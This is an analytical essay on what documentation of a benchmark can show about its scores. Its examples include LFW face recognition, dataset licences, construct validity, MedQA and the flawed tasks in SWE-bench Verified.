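With 3,000 pairs, the bound is 0.1%. At that rate, a search through a million photographs of other people would produce about 1,000 false matches. The system's true rate may be far lower. If it is one in a million, the same search would produce about one false match, and the system would almost certainly get a perfect score on LFW. The police force therefore can't tell from a perfect score whether to expect one false match or 1,000.

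The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which is not entirely true. LFW fills the 6,000 places in its non-matching pairs from 5,749 people, so some people appear more than once. The calculation also assumes that the pairs resemble the comparisons in a real search. LFW pairs two people at random, so they often differ in sex, age or ethnicity, while the residents of one city may look more alike and the suspect's picture may come from a poor camera. Finally, it assumes that the vendor uses the same threshold for declaring a match as in the test and did not tune the system on the test pairs, which anyone can download. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues agreed in 2007 that a secret test set would be safer, but they published theirs for practical reasons.

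If any of these assumptions fails, the true rate could exceed 0.1%, and there could be more than 1,000 false matches. Mistakes in the answer key have little effect on this calculation, because the known mistakes that affect scores are all in pairs marked as the same person, and the bound depends only on the 3,000 pairs marked as different people.

LFW's 13,233 photographs can be combined into more than 87 million pairs, but these would provide much less evidence than their number suggests because they would all reuse the same 5,749 faces. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take about 3 million independent pairs without a false match.

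Learned-Miller and colleagues made a similar point before the disclaimer, with a smaller example. They imagine a security system for an office building with 901 people on file and software that is 99% accurate at comparing two faces. When an employee arrives, the software should match the employee to the right person on file and also to about nine of the other 900. It then has to choose among these ten similar faces. If it chooses correctly half the time, which they would consider impressive, it identifies only 50% of employees.

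LFW scores are more informative about one-to-one checks. If a door compares each visitor's face with the photograph on the pass they present, a perfect LFW score suggests that a random stranger holding a stolen pass would get through at most about once in 1,000 attempts. A thief who picks the pass of someone similar-looking would get through more often. Fine-grained LFW, a later version of the test, replaced the 3,000 random non-matching pairs with pairs of lookalikes for this reason. So the disclaimer is right that an LFW score cannot establish that a product is suitable, even for a door. But someone choosing software to sort family photographs could still reasonably prefer a system that scores 99% to one that scores 85%.

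### Licences as limits on use

The disclaimer has no legal force, and LFW's makers never issued a licence. If they had issued one that prohibited commercial use, they could at least have threatened offenders with legal action, but experience with other datasets suggests this might not have changed much.

Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million face pictures, in 2016 for non-commercial research only. Peng and colleagues searched GitHub and found 21 repositories offering models trained on these pictures. Only 3 repeated the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 offered their models under licences that permit commercial use. A programmer who downloaded a model from one of those 18 might never have learned that the restriction existed. After Microsoft took down the dataset's website in 2019, the original licence was no longer officially available.

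It is also unclear whether a restriction on data covers models trained on it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is likewise restricted to non-commercial research and education, yet widely used programming tools come with models trained on it. When users of one such tool, PyTorch, asked whether they could use these models commercially, a PyTorch representative suggested that they probably could but called it "a subjective matter of comfort". Dataset makers can avoid this ambiguity by stating whether their terms cover trained models, and the Montreal Data License provides wording for this.

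Peng and colleagues call their evidence on commercial use preliminary and anecdotal. Their count also cannot include companies that read Microsoft's terms and decided not to use the data, so licences may deter some users. But the 18 repositories show that a restriction easily gets lost when people pass on something made from the data.

A licence's wording can leave other gaps. DukeMTMC's licence prohibited commercial use, but that did not stop government agencies from using the dataset. People other than a dataset's makers can also hold rights to its contents. Harvey describes MegaFace, a face recognition benchmark built from Flickr photographs. Most of the photographers had not licensed their pictures for commercial use, but researchers affiliated with Amazon, Google and Samsung used the benchmark anyway.

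Licences have a more basic limitation for someone reading a benchmark score, because they govern what people do with data, such as copying it or training on it. A police force that buys software because of an LFW score may never have downloaded the photographs, in which case it has no licence to break. Even if the vendor complied with every term, its score would not show that the software can search a million faces.

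### How much weight the makers' purpose should carry

Even if licences work poorly, a record of the makers' purpose might guide people who want to use a benchmark well. One objection is that makers cannot foresee how others will use their data. LFW offers some support for this, because in 2020 researchers added artificial face masks to its pictures to study face recognition during the COVID-19 pandemic, a use nobody could have planned for in 2007.

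The commercial use of LFW was easier to predict. Peng and colleagues point out that researchers usually create benchmarks for problems that no product can yet solve. A successful benchmark helps make such products possible, and their sellers then want to cite it. More importantly, LFW's makers could have warned against this use without predicting it. They knew in 2007 that the test had 3,000 non-matching pairs, so they could have written then that a perfect score would not show how a system performs in a large search.

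Another objection is that makers have no special authority over what others do with their data. This is largely right as far as conclusions are concerned. Whether a score supports a conclusion does not depend on the makers' approval. Their hopeful remark in 2007 about complete systems, for example, is no evidence that such systems work. But makers know things that outsiders do not, such as how they drew the pairs and whom they left out. The most valuable part of the 2019 disclaimer is therefore its list of reasons, which a buyer can check against the photographs.

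Unplanned uses can also be productive. If everyone had kept to the Berkeley group's original purpose, LFW would not exist. Much of the later progress on LFW came from outside training data, which the 2007 rules did not provide for. A norm of using datasets only as their makers intended would have prevented some of the field's most useful work along with the misleading advertisements.

But LFW's makers relabelled the Berkeley pictures by hand before reporting scores on them. In the original collection, 23% of the names were wrong, which was good enough for a study of how software can use captions to name faces but would have made a poor answer key. The relabelling produced the evidence that the new use required. The vendors who moved LFW from research to sales did no comparable work to show that its scores predict how a product performs. Whether somebody has tested a new use matters more than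 whether it departs from the stated purpose, but a departure is a good reason to check.

Erik Learned-Miller, one of LFW's makers, has come to a similar view. In UMass Amherst's *Facial Recognition*, he rejects the idea that a "magic database" could certify every face recognition system, because any database will represent some groups poorly. He prefers the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration. To get its surgical software approved, his former company had to document it thoroughly and devise a scientifically valid test of its safety and effectiveness. Under this approach, a social media filter and a police body camera would need different tests, even if they ran the same software. For the search through driving-licence photographs, the vendor would have to test the system on a collection of similar size and quality.

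New evidence helps later readers only if someone adds it to the documentation. Peng and colleagues want makers to keep monitoring how people use their datasets and to revise the documentation and terms accordingly. They acknowledge that this would be a burden on dataset makers, who told them that the work already earns little recognition and that having to look after a dataset for years could discourage people from making one. LFW's makers took on much of this work, but they did not add the disclaimer until five years after the first three vendors of 2014 had posted their scores.

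A late correction can change how people should read older results. The reasons in the 2019 disclaimer concern photographs and test pairs from 2007, so they apply equally to a score from 2015. Anyone judging what that score shows should therefore read both the current documentation and the version the vendor had at the time.

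## When a documented benchmark supports a conclusion

Psychologists had to work out what a test score shows long before AI researchers did. They can't measure intelligence or depression directly, as they can height, so they infer them from a person's answers and then have to defend the inference. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called this defence construct validation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains that a test needs it whenever someone reads the score as a measure of something that can't be measured directly. This includes reading a benchmark score as showing that a model can tell an urgent request from a routine one, or that it understands language.

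Several kinds of evidence can show that a test has construct validity, or measures what people say it measures. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, illustrate them with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s. Psychologists have compared people's scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses to check criterion validity. They have also checked content validity, or whether the questions cover all aspects of depression. A 1982 study found that the questionnaire captured six of the nine official criteria, covered two partially and left out agitation. Another check is whether scores rise and fall with other measures of depression but not with measures of unrelated traits. Cronbach and Meehl kept construct validity separate from criterion and content validity, but since the psychologist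 Samuel Messick's work in the 1980s, theorists have tended to treat all this evidence as bearing on construct validity.

Theorists disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of a conclusion drawn from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible but use the second. That view is also more useful to someone reading a vendor's brochure, because the same test can support one conclusion and not another. LFW scores, for example, were good evidence about research methods but poor evidence about products.

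Freiesleben and Zezulka also break a conclusion into steps, each with its own conditions. Most claims about benchmarks involve three steps, going from the test's items to similar items, then to the ability the benchmark is named for, and then to performance in a real setting. They compare these steps to the spans of a bridge, an image they take from the validity theorist Michael Kane. If one step fails, the conclusion may fail even though the others hold.

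### From these items to similar items

This is the statistical step, and it requires enough independent items drawn from one population. The relevant provenance facts are where the makers found the items, how they chose among them, what they discarded, and how long the material had been public before the model's training began.

The way the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, were chosen determines which other pictures count as similar to them. Its makers gathered pictures through web search engines, had at least ten paid online workers check each one, and dropped those on which the workers disagreed. A good score is therefore evidence about pictures that people easily agree on, and a reader who knows about the filtering won't extend it to ambiguous ones.

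The most direct test of this step is to build a second test set by the same procedure, as Benjamin Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet in 2019. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how the pictures had been collected. If the cause had been researchers adjusting their methods to the old test set over the years, the newer, more accurate models should have lost more than the older ones, but they lost less.

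Their experiment depended on documentation, since they needed a written record of the original procedure to repeat it. They followed that procedure closely but still ended up with a slightly different population of pictures. They had to run the models to find out how much that difference mattered, because they couldn't tell from the documentation.

### From the items to the named ability

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels between an idea and a number. For the repairs test, the background concept is the everyday idea of urgency. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, such as "a fault that could injure someone or damage the building within a day". The measurement instrument consists of the messages, the clerks' instructions and the scoring rule, and the measurements are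 the results on single messages. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. If the firm did the same, each clerk may have used their own idea of urgency, and a record that "two clerks marked each message urgent or routine" would still be true.

The relevant facts about a benchmark's origins are how its makers defined the ability, why they chose these items, what instructions the labellers received, and which answers the scoring rule accepts. ImageNet shows why the scoring rule matters. Each picture has one official label, but an estimated 20% of the pictures could reasonably have several, so the ImageNet competition gave each system five guesses per picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system which guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.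 A system that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no marks, even if the picture shows a similar dog sitting in a street.

Comparing a test's scores with scores on other tests provides evidence that a description of the test alone can't. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires that benchmarks meant to measure mathematical reasoning identify, to some degree, the same models as good at it (convergent validity), and that their scores be distinguishable from scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). If systems' scores on the repairs test followed their scores on an anger-detection test more closely than their scores on another urgency test, the clerks had probably been marking angry messages as urgent. They may not have known they were doing this, in which case they couldn't have recorded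 it in the datasheet.

Many benchmark makers don't even define what they are trying to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability or behaviour the benchmark was supposed to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Evidence or reasons for thinking the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. These percentages are approximate. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

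A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued for its validity, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it concludes from such figures that many benchmarks are largely useless. Bean and colleagues' own worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics, although they note that its makers did no error analysis and kept no items secret. They have more doubts about it as a test of logical reasoning, partly because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated that skill from reasoning.

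Reused data make this step harder, because someone else chose the items for another purpose. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused items from existing benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams or other existing material. (Elsewhere they give 38.2% for previous benchmarks and exams combined, which is inconsistent with the 42.6%.) Their example is AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model handles larger ones.

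They recommend that makers prefer new data. Makers who do reuse a dataset should say so, report the original's strengths and limitations, explain what they changed and how it improves validity, and compare models' scores on the old and new versions. Most of this is documentation, but the score comparison is an experiment, and without it readers would have only the makers' word that the changes were improvements.

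### Can any benchmark certify a general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that for some abilities this step can never succeed. Their paper takes its title from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is devoted to carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They compare this museum to ImageNet, which its makers presented as a map of the world of objects, and to GLUE, a set of English-language tasks whose name stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation.

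Their argument is roughly that any dataset is finite, and that particular people assembled it at a particular time from what they could get. "Language understanding" has no agreed list of parts for a test to cover, so benchmark makers cannot choose tasks systematically and fall back on convenience. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, file formats and whether existing systems left enough room for improvement. The result had no tasks on how context changes what a speaker means, and it did not properly test negation. Adding such tasks would improve GLUE, but others would always be missing. A high score is therefore evidence about the included tasks and not about language understanding in general.

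People still draw general conclusions from benchmark scores. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model overtook the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

Finite data can't be the whole problem, because a pollster can learn a good deal about a country of 50 million from 1,000 interviews. But the pollster has a defined population and a way to sample it at random, and GLUE's makers had neither. The argument is therefore strong against claims about open-ended abilities. It is much weaker against a claim that a model can sort a particular office's repair requests, because someone could list a year's messages and draw a sample.

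ImageNet's later history also limits the argument. Raji and colleagues report that 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% from China, which is good reason to doubt that a model's accuracy will be the same elsewhere. But Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2019 study of 16 models whose ranking on ImageNet was almost the same as their ranking on other picture-sorting tasks. Later studies with newly built datasets found large drops in accuracy but similarly stable rankings. ImageNet scores were thus good evidence of which models would do better on other datasets, though not of how accurate they would be, and a description of where the pictures came from could not have shown this.

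Raji and colleagues say they don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and they call effective benchmarks critical to progress. They accept that GLUE can show whether a model performs well across the tasks it includes, and that the rise of deep learning would not have been possible without ImageNet. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope and context. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as designing test items that probe one weakness at a time, analyzing a system's errors, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

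### Source users and target users

The step from an ability to a real setting depends on who contributed to the benchmark and who will rely on its scores. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) use "source users" for the people whose content and judgments went into a benchmark, and "target users" for the people whose needs its scores are meant to reflect. The source users of the repairs test are the tenants who wrote in January and the two clerks. Its target users are the tenants and staff of every office that might buy software based on a score. The provenance facts that matter for this step are who the source users were, the conditions under which they wrote or judged, and which target users the makers had in mind.

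Nayeem and Rafiei audited the public documentation of 16 resources, of which 11 were text benchmarks and five were large collections of captioned pictures. Two doctoral students, one of them an author of the paper, rated each resource on six criteria. They gave 0 if the information was absent, 1 if the documentation mentioned it, and 2 if users could inspect or apply it, for instance through a data field or a scoring rule. They disagreed on only one of the 96 ratings.

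| What the documentation covers | Resources that mention it | Resources that give it in usable form |
|---|---|---|
| Source users | 16 | 16 |
| Target users or setting | 16 | 0 |
| People who labelled the data | 9 | 0 |
| Conventions for spelling, dates and units | 4 | 1 |
| How the scorer treats alternative answers | 12 | 11 |
| Web addresses, languages or places of origin | 6 | 5 |

All 16 resources documented their source users in usable form, but none did so for their target users. Part of this contrast comes from the rating scale, which gives only a 1 to a plain sentence naming the intended users. It is also easier to attach a data field to a source website than to a future audience. The makers did say something about whom or what their benchmarks were for, but none gave readers a way to work out which people or settings a score applies to. The picture collections are unusual benchmarks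 because they serve mainly to train models, but the 11 text benchmarks alone show the same gap.

Nayeem and Rafiei also searched the text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American forms were the majority of matches in all 11, from 62.4% in MedQA, a medical benchmark, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. They were still the majority in eight when spelling was left out. These shares don't measure how common such forms are, and only 7.59% of TruthfulQA's items contained any. In four of the five picture collections, captions named the United States more often than any other country, and Iceland came narrowly first in the fifth. A country's share of the mentions closely followed its share of economic output, with an average rank correlation of 0.78. The American share also varied with language, and in a separate comparison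 of Wikipedia captions it was 20.0% in English and 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese.

American spelling in an answer key can lower a system's score, even if it does no harm in the questions. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this on DROP, a reading test with questions that often involve numbers or dates. They began with 23 answers and discarded 11 that the official scorer didn't fully accept even in their original form. They rewrote the other 12, which came from 11 questions, with a different regional spelling or date order, such as "21 April 2025" for "April 21, 2025". The meaning stayed the same, but the share that the scorer accepted as exact matches fell from 100% to 33.3%, a drop of 66.7 points (95% confidence interval 36.4 to 92.3). DROP's other official measure, which gives partial credit for shared words, fell from 100% to 77.2%.

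The interval is wide because there were only 12 answers. The starting figure of 100% also results from how the answers were selected, and the experiment didn't involve a model. It therefore shows that the scorer can reject correct answers, but not how often it would do so for a real model across all of DROP. Other scorers are less strict. TruthfulQA's method checks whether an answer is closer to a list of correct answers than to a list of incorrect ones. On 33 rewritten answers, three of its four correctness measures didn't change and the fourth fell by 6.1 points.

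The same audit had given DROP the top rating for documenting how its scorer treats alternative answers. Nayeem and Rafiei were able to find the flaw because the scoring rule was public and anyone could run it. But a reader who knew only that the rule was fully documented would have had no reason to suspect a flaw.

### A licensing examination as a benchmark

Suppose a hospital reads that a system scored 90% on MedQA and considers letting its doctors consult the system about diagnoses. Jin, Pan and colleagues built MedQA from professional medical board exams, with 12,723 questions in English and more in Chinese (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). The best method they tried got 36.7% of the English questions right. They intended the benchmark as a hard challenge for question-answering systems, not as a measure of whether software is ready for a hospital.

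The English test set has 1,273 questions. If they are a fair sample and the system hasn't seen them before, its true accuracy on similar exam questions probably lies between about 88% and 92%. This inference is fairly sound, apart from the risk that old exam questions were in the training data. More questions would narrow the range, but it would still apply only to similar exam questions. *OpenMedEval* covers 326,000 medical questions from 93 datasets, but warns that strong scores do not guarantee clinical usefulness, because exams present idealised cases with complete information.

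The next step is to infer medical knowledge or diagnostic ability from answers to exam questions. A sample question in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure, lists his medicines, pulse and heart murmur, and asks for the most likely cause of the findings. Someone has already chosen the relevant facts, and the right answer is among the options. Alaa and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse as they added options. They also compared MedQA with notes from a large academic medical centre and found that the benchmark had proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment, while the notes mentioned far more medical concepts, many irrelevant to the decision at hand.

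They then tested whether MedQA scores predict performance on real cases. For each question, they found ten patient records in which a doctor's assessment included the same drug or diagnosis as the correct answer. GPT-4 got 71% of the MedQA questions right but only 28% of the matched cases. Llama 3 got 54% of the questions and 48% of the cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation across seven models as modest, but the figures they report show almost none. Models were slightly more accurate on cases matched to questions they had answered correctly, with accuracy rising from 48% to 56% for Llama 3 and from 28% to 29% for GPT-4.

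All seven models are long out of date, so these numbers don't show what current systems can do. They are only preliminary evidence about MedQA, because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score, and two cases with the same diagnosis may have little else in common.

In the last step, the hospital infers from the system's diagnostic ability that its own doctors will make better diagnoses. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose a short form for examining this inference. They call the form a BenchmarkCard, though it differs from Sokol and colleagues' format of the same name. The benchmark's makers answer six factual questions about its intended use and design, and anyone considering a system then notes whether each design assumption holds in their setting.

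Raman and colleagues filled in the form for licensing exams, using doctors' work on real hospital cases as the setting. The assumption that the exam writers' expertise carries over holds in part, though real queries look different. The other four assumptions fail. The exam supplies all the information at the start, while a doctor has to gather it. It involves a single reply rather than a conversation. It treats the system's answer as the final decision, though in a hospital the doctor decides. It measures correct exam answers rather than correct diagnoses of patients. Raman and colleagues cite *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on real hospital records and found that performance fell by up to 15%.

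A single reply also doesn't show how mistakes add up. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* observes that doctors make a connected series of decisions, from symptoms through tests to treatment. If a case involves five decisions and a system gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right in only 59% of cases.

Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions by the evidence that can test them. *Task assumptions* are about the conversation with the system, such as who writes the queries and how many turns they take, so researchers can test them on samples of real conversations. *Outcome assumptions* are about what people do with the answer, so researchers need data on people's decisions or health to test them. A better benchmark can remove the need for a task assumption but not for an outcome assumption.

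To estimate how much each assumption matters, they write the gap between performance in use, *R<sub>D</sub>*, and on the benchmark, *R<sub>B</sub>*, as a sum:

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

In this formula, *f* is the system and Γ<sub>a</sub> is the change from dropping assumption *a*. They apply it to a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The trial used cases that doctors wrote for it, not exam questions, and its participants were members of the public, so its numbers do not apply to MedQA or to the hospital's doctors.

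Given a doctor's full description of a case, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% with single queries in patients' own words and to 64% with multi-turn conversations. When real participants consulted the models and decided for themselves, they identified the condition 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues therefore attribute 31 of the 61 lost percentage points to task assumptions (12 to who wrote the queries and 19 to the form of the conversation) and 30 to outcome assumptions.

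The split between the 12 and the 19 depends on the order in which Raman and colleagues drop the assumptions. The 30 is a remainder, so it also includes anything else that differed between the last two conditions. Filling in their form before the trial would have shown that the benchmark didn't involve patients' own queries, conversations or decisions, but not that these differences would lower performance by 61 points rather than 5. Raman and colleagues say they have not yet validated the form.

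### What a record can rule out and what it cannot establish

Documentation can show that a score does not support a conclusion, but it cannot by itself show that the score does. A conclusion depends on all the assumptions that link it to the score, so one recorded fact that contradicts any of them is enough to undermine it. For instance, because of the January dates in the repairs test, the score alone cannot support a promise of 90% accuracy over the whole year. To establish that promise, someone would have to show that every assumption holds, including some about the vendor's training data or the office's tenants that the firm cannot record.

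An unsupported conclusion may still be true. The system might do just as well in July, and testing it on 200 messages from July could show that, although the January test could not. A suspicious fact in a benchmark's record is a reason to withhold belief and investigate further. Sometimes the investigation is reassuring, as it was for ImageNet's rankings.

If the housing office tried ten systems on real mail, it could do without the test's history, as one objection to premise 1 points out. But it would need to know similar things about the trial, such as which month's mail it covered and whether the clerks who corrected the systems' mistakes saw the systems' answers first. The premise is therefore too strong if it means that people must know a benchmark's history before they can use its scores. It holds in the weaker sense that the origin and labels of whatever data support a conclusion affect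 how widely it applies.

The missing support has to come from observation, and some of it is easy to collect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish results for each item as well as the total. Readers could then see whether a system's errors cluster in, for example, long messages, and whether the items it fails are related to the ability in question. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only how well each benchmark predicted performance, so that patient data stay within the hospital.

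Trials with real users cost more, and one objection to Raman and colleagues' approach is that nobody can afford to test every assumption. They reply that a few samples from the real setting are enough to test task assumptions, and that their staged procedure reserves behavioural studies and randomised trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most and that earlier research hasn't settled. This reply is more convincing for a hospital system than for a small buyer, who will rarely run a randomised trial.

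But the procedure can be scaled down. The housing office could start by comparing the firm's datasheet with its own mail, which would show that the firm's messages came from January. It could then have clerks label a few hundred messages from other months, including enough urgent ones to estimate how many the system misses, and run the system on them. If the results hold up, it could let the system sort live requests for a month while a clerk still reads every message, and count how often staff leave an urgent repair waiting because the system labeled it routine.

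## Benchmarks built from earlier datasets

The firm behind the repairs test collected new material, but Bean and colleagues found that many benchmark makers reuse existing data. Anyone judging a score on such a benchmark also needs to know about the earlier datasets that the benchmark draws on, directly or indirectly. A lineage graph shows these datasets.

Li and colleagues use a directed graph in which each arrow runs from a source to a dataset built with it. Suppose a firm merges the Spanish translation of the repairs test with 300 requests from Madrid. One arrow runs from the original test to the Spanish one, and two more run from the Spanish test and the Madrid collection to the merged one. A search for the merged test's ancestors stops at the original test and the Madrid collection, because neither has a known source. A dataset may have no known source because somebody collected new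 material for it, or because nobody recorded where its material came from.

Besides translating and merging datasets, people derive new ones by filtering, which keeps only some of the items, and by relabelling, which gives the items new answers. What carries over from the earlier dataset to the new one depends on the operation.

| Operation | Example | What passes on | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
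| Filtering | Keep the 150 shortest messages | The kept items, with their labels and label errors | The mix of items |
| Relabelling | Have a plumber mark all 200 again | The messages and their limits of scope | The answer key |
| Translating | Put the messages into Spanish | The labels, label errors and topics | The wording, and sometimes whether a label still fits |
| Merging | Add 300 messages from Madrid | Whatever was in each source | The proportions |

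Suppose someone builds a benchmark by translating English messages from January into Spanish and keeping the labels that clerks gave them. If the clerks marked a gas leak as routine, the Spanish version repeats the mistake. Scores on the Spanish messages are also no better evidence about July than scores on the originals. A model trained on the English messages and their labels may recognise the Spanish ones. Licence terms are supposed to carry over too, but people often drop them, as most of those who shared models trained on MS-Celeb-1M did.

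### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Corrections and warnings about a dataset appear in its derivatives only if someone adds them. Peng and colleagues studied what happens when nobody does. They collected papers that cited Labeled Faces in the Wild, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or their derivatives, and one member of the team read a sample of 946 to record which datasets each had used. They identified 41 derivatives, consisting of 35 datasets and six kinds of trained model. Twenty-one made a new application possible, and seven added labels such as gender or ethnicity.

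The makers of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M withdrew both datasets in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the pictures and how others were using them. Researchers kept using the datasets anyway. In a sample of about 20% of the relevant papers, those published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, mostly through derivatives. If the sample is representative, the totals for that year were roughly 365 and 270. The true numbers are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues kept finding derivatives that were missing from their list and knew of no systematic way to find them all. Some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before the withdrawal, so not all of these researchers ignored it.

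Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derivatives containing its images were still available. Researchers used the most popular derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, far more often than the original. It was a set of cropped images for person re-identification. The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M had not clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for violating rules on research with human subjects, but not through an official channel.

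The datasets were withdrawn for ethical reasons, so the withdrawals don't show that scores on them were wrong. But a notice about bad labels would have had to reach the same people, and with a lineage graph the datasets' makers would at least know whom to notify.

### A score has two lineages behind it

A model's training data has ancestors of its own, and a benchmark score depends on them as well as on the benchmark's. Suppose a model trained on a share *q* of a benchmark's items. It answers a share *a* of the unseen items correctly and a share *b* of those it has seen. If the seen items are no easier than the others, its expected score is

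$$S = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

With *a* = 50%, *b* = 90% and *q* = 38%, the score is about 65%, which is 15 points above the model's accuracy on new items. The training data's lineage determines *q*. The benchmark's lineage affects what *a* and *b* mean, because both measure agreement with an answer key that may contain inherited mistakes. A benchmark's makers rarely know *q*, so supporting the second premise of the argument also requires a record of the training data.

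A score can mislead even if the test items weren't in the training data. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) list four other ways this can happen. A model may have trained on the documents the makers used to write the items. It may have trained on later reports of an event that the test asks it to predict. It may have seen so many similar items that it can answer from the pattern alone. Or it may find the answer during the test, on the web or among the files it has to work with. They point out that keeping the test secret prevents none of these.

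### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. For each task, the model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. Automated tests that the model can't see then check its solution. Some are tests that the project's programmers submitted with their fix, and others check whether the rest of the program still works.

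OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering SWE-bench. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 93 professional developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers independently reviewing each one. OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, after an audit of 138 of those tasks, the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same.

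OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task's tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the fault report doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the report didn't describe. In one case, the programmers had fixed three faults at once, so the tests covered all three although the task described only one. Another 5.1% had other problems.

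The narrow and wide tests both came from the parent dataset, SWE-bench. Programmers had written each test to check one particular fix, but SWE-bench's makers used them to judge every possible fix. OpenAI's filter removed many bad cases but left others. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate automated check, which found that the programmers' fix doesn't match the bug report in 68 of the 500 tasks (13.6%). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that the reviewers missed so much because a test can look reasonable until someone tries a correct solution that the test's writers hadn't thought of, and in 2024 the reviewers had fewer good solutions to try.

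### What a score of 80.9% implied

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was 80.9%. This equals 404.5 tasks out of 500, and developers often average over several runs, so half a task is possible. Without the roughly 82 flawed tasks (16.4%), 418 remain. If the system failed all the flawed tasks, it solved nearly all the others. If it passed all the flawed tasks, it did much worse on the others. Its success rate *p* on the 418 therefore satisfies

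$$\frac{404.5-82}{418}\approx 77.2\% \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{404.5}{418}\approx 96.8\%$$

Systems with the same score could have solved almost all of the sound tasks or failed more than a fifth of them.

The calculation assumes that OpenAI's engineers judged the 82 correctly and that the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. The second assumption is reasonable for tests that reject correct solutions, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its o3 model often failed, and such tests should mostly turn up among those tasks. But it also assumes that solutions that pass the tests are correct, which is often false. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that stricter tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously accepted solutions from the 30 best-performing systems. The leading system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. If the same share of the 80.9% system's accepted solutions were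 wrong, it would have correctly solved about 65% of the 500 tasks. A language model wrote the additional tests, so some of them may be too strict.

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass, no score could exceed 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview* had not been sure such a score was possible. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must have passed more than 50 of the flawed ones. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original fixes, or OpenAI's engineers may have been too strict in judging tasks flawed. Anthropic concluded from its own analysis that memorisation did not explain the model's improvement.

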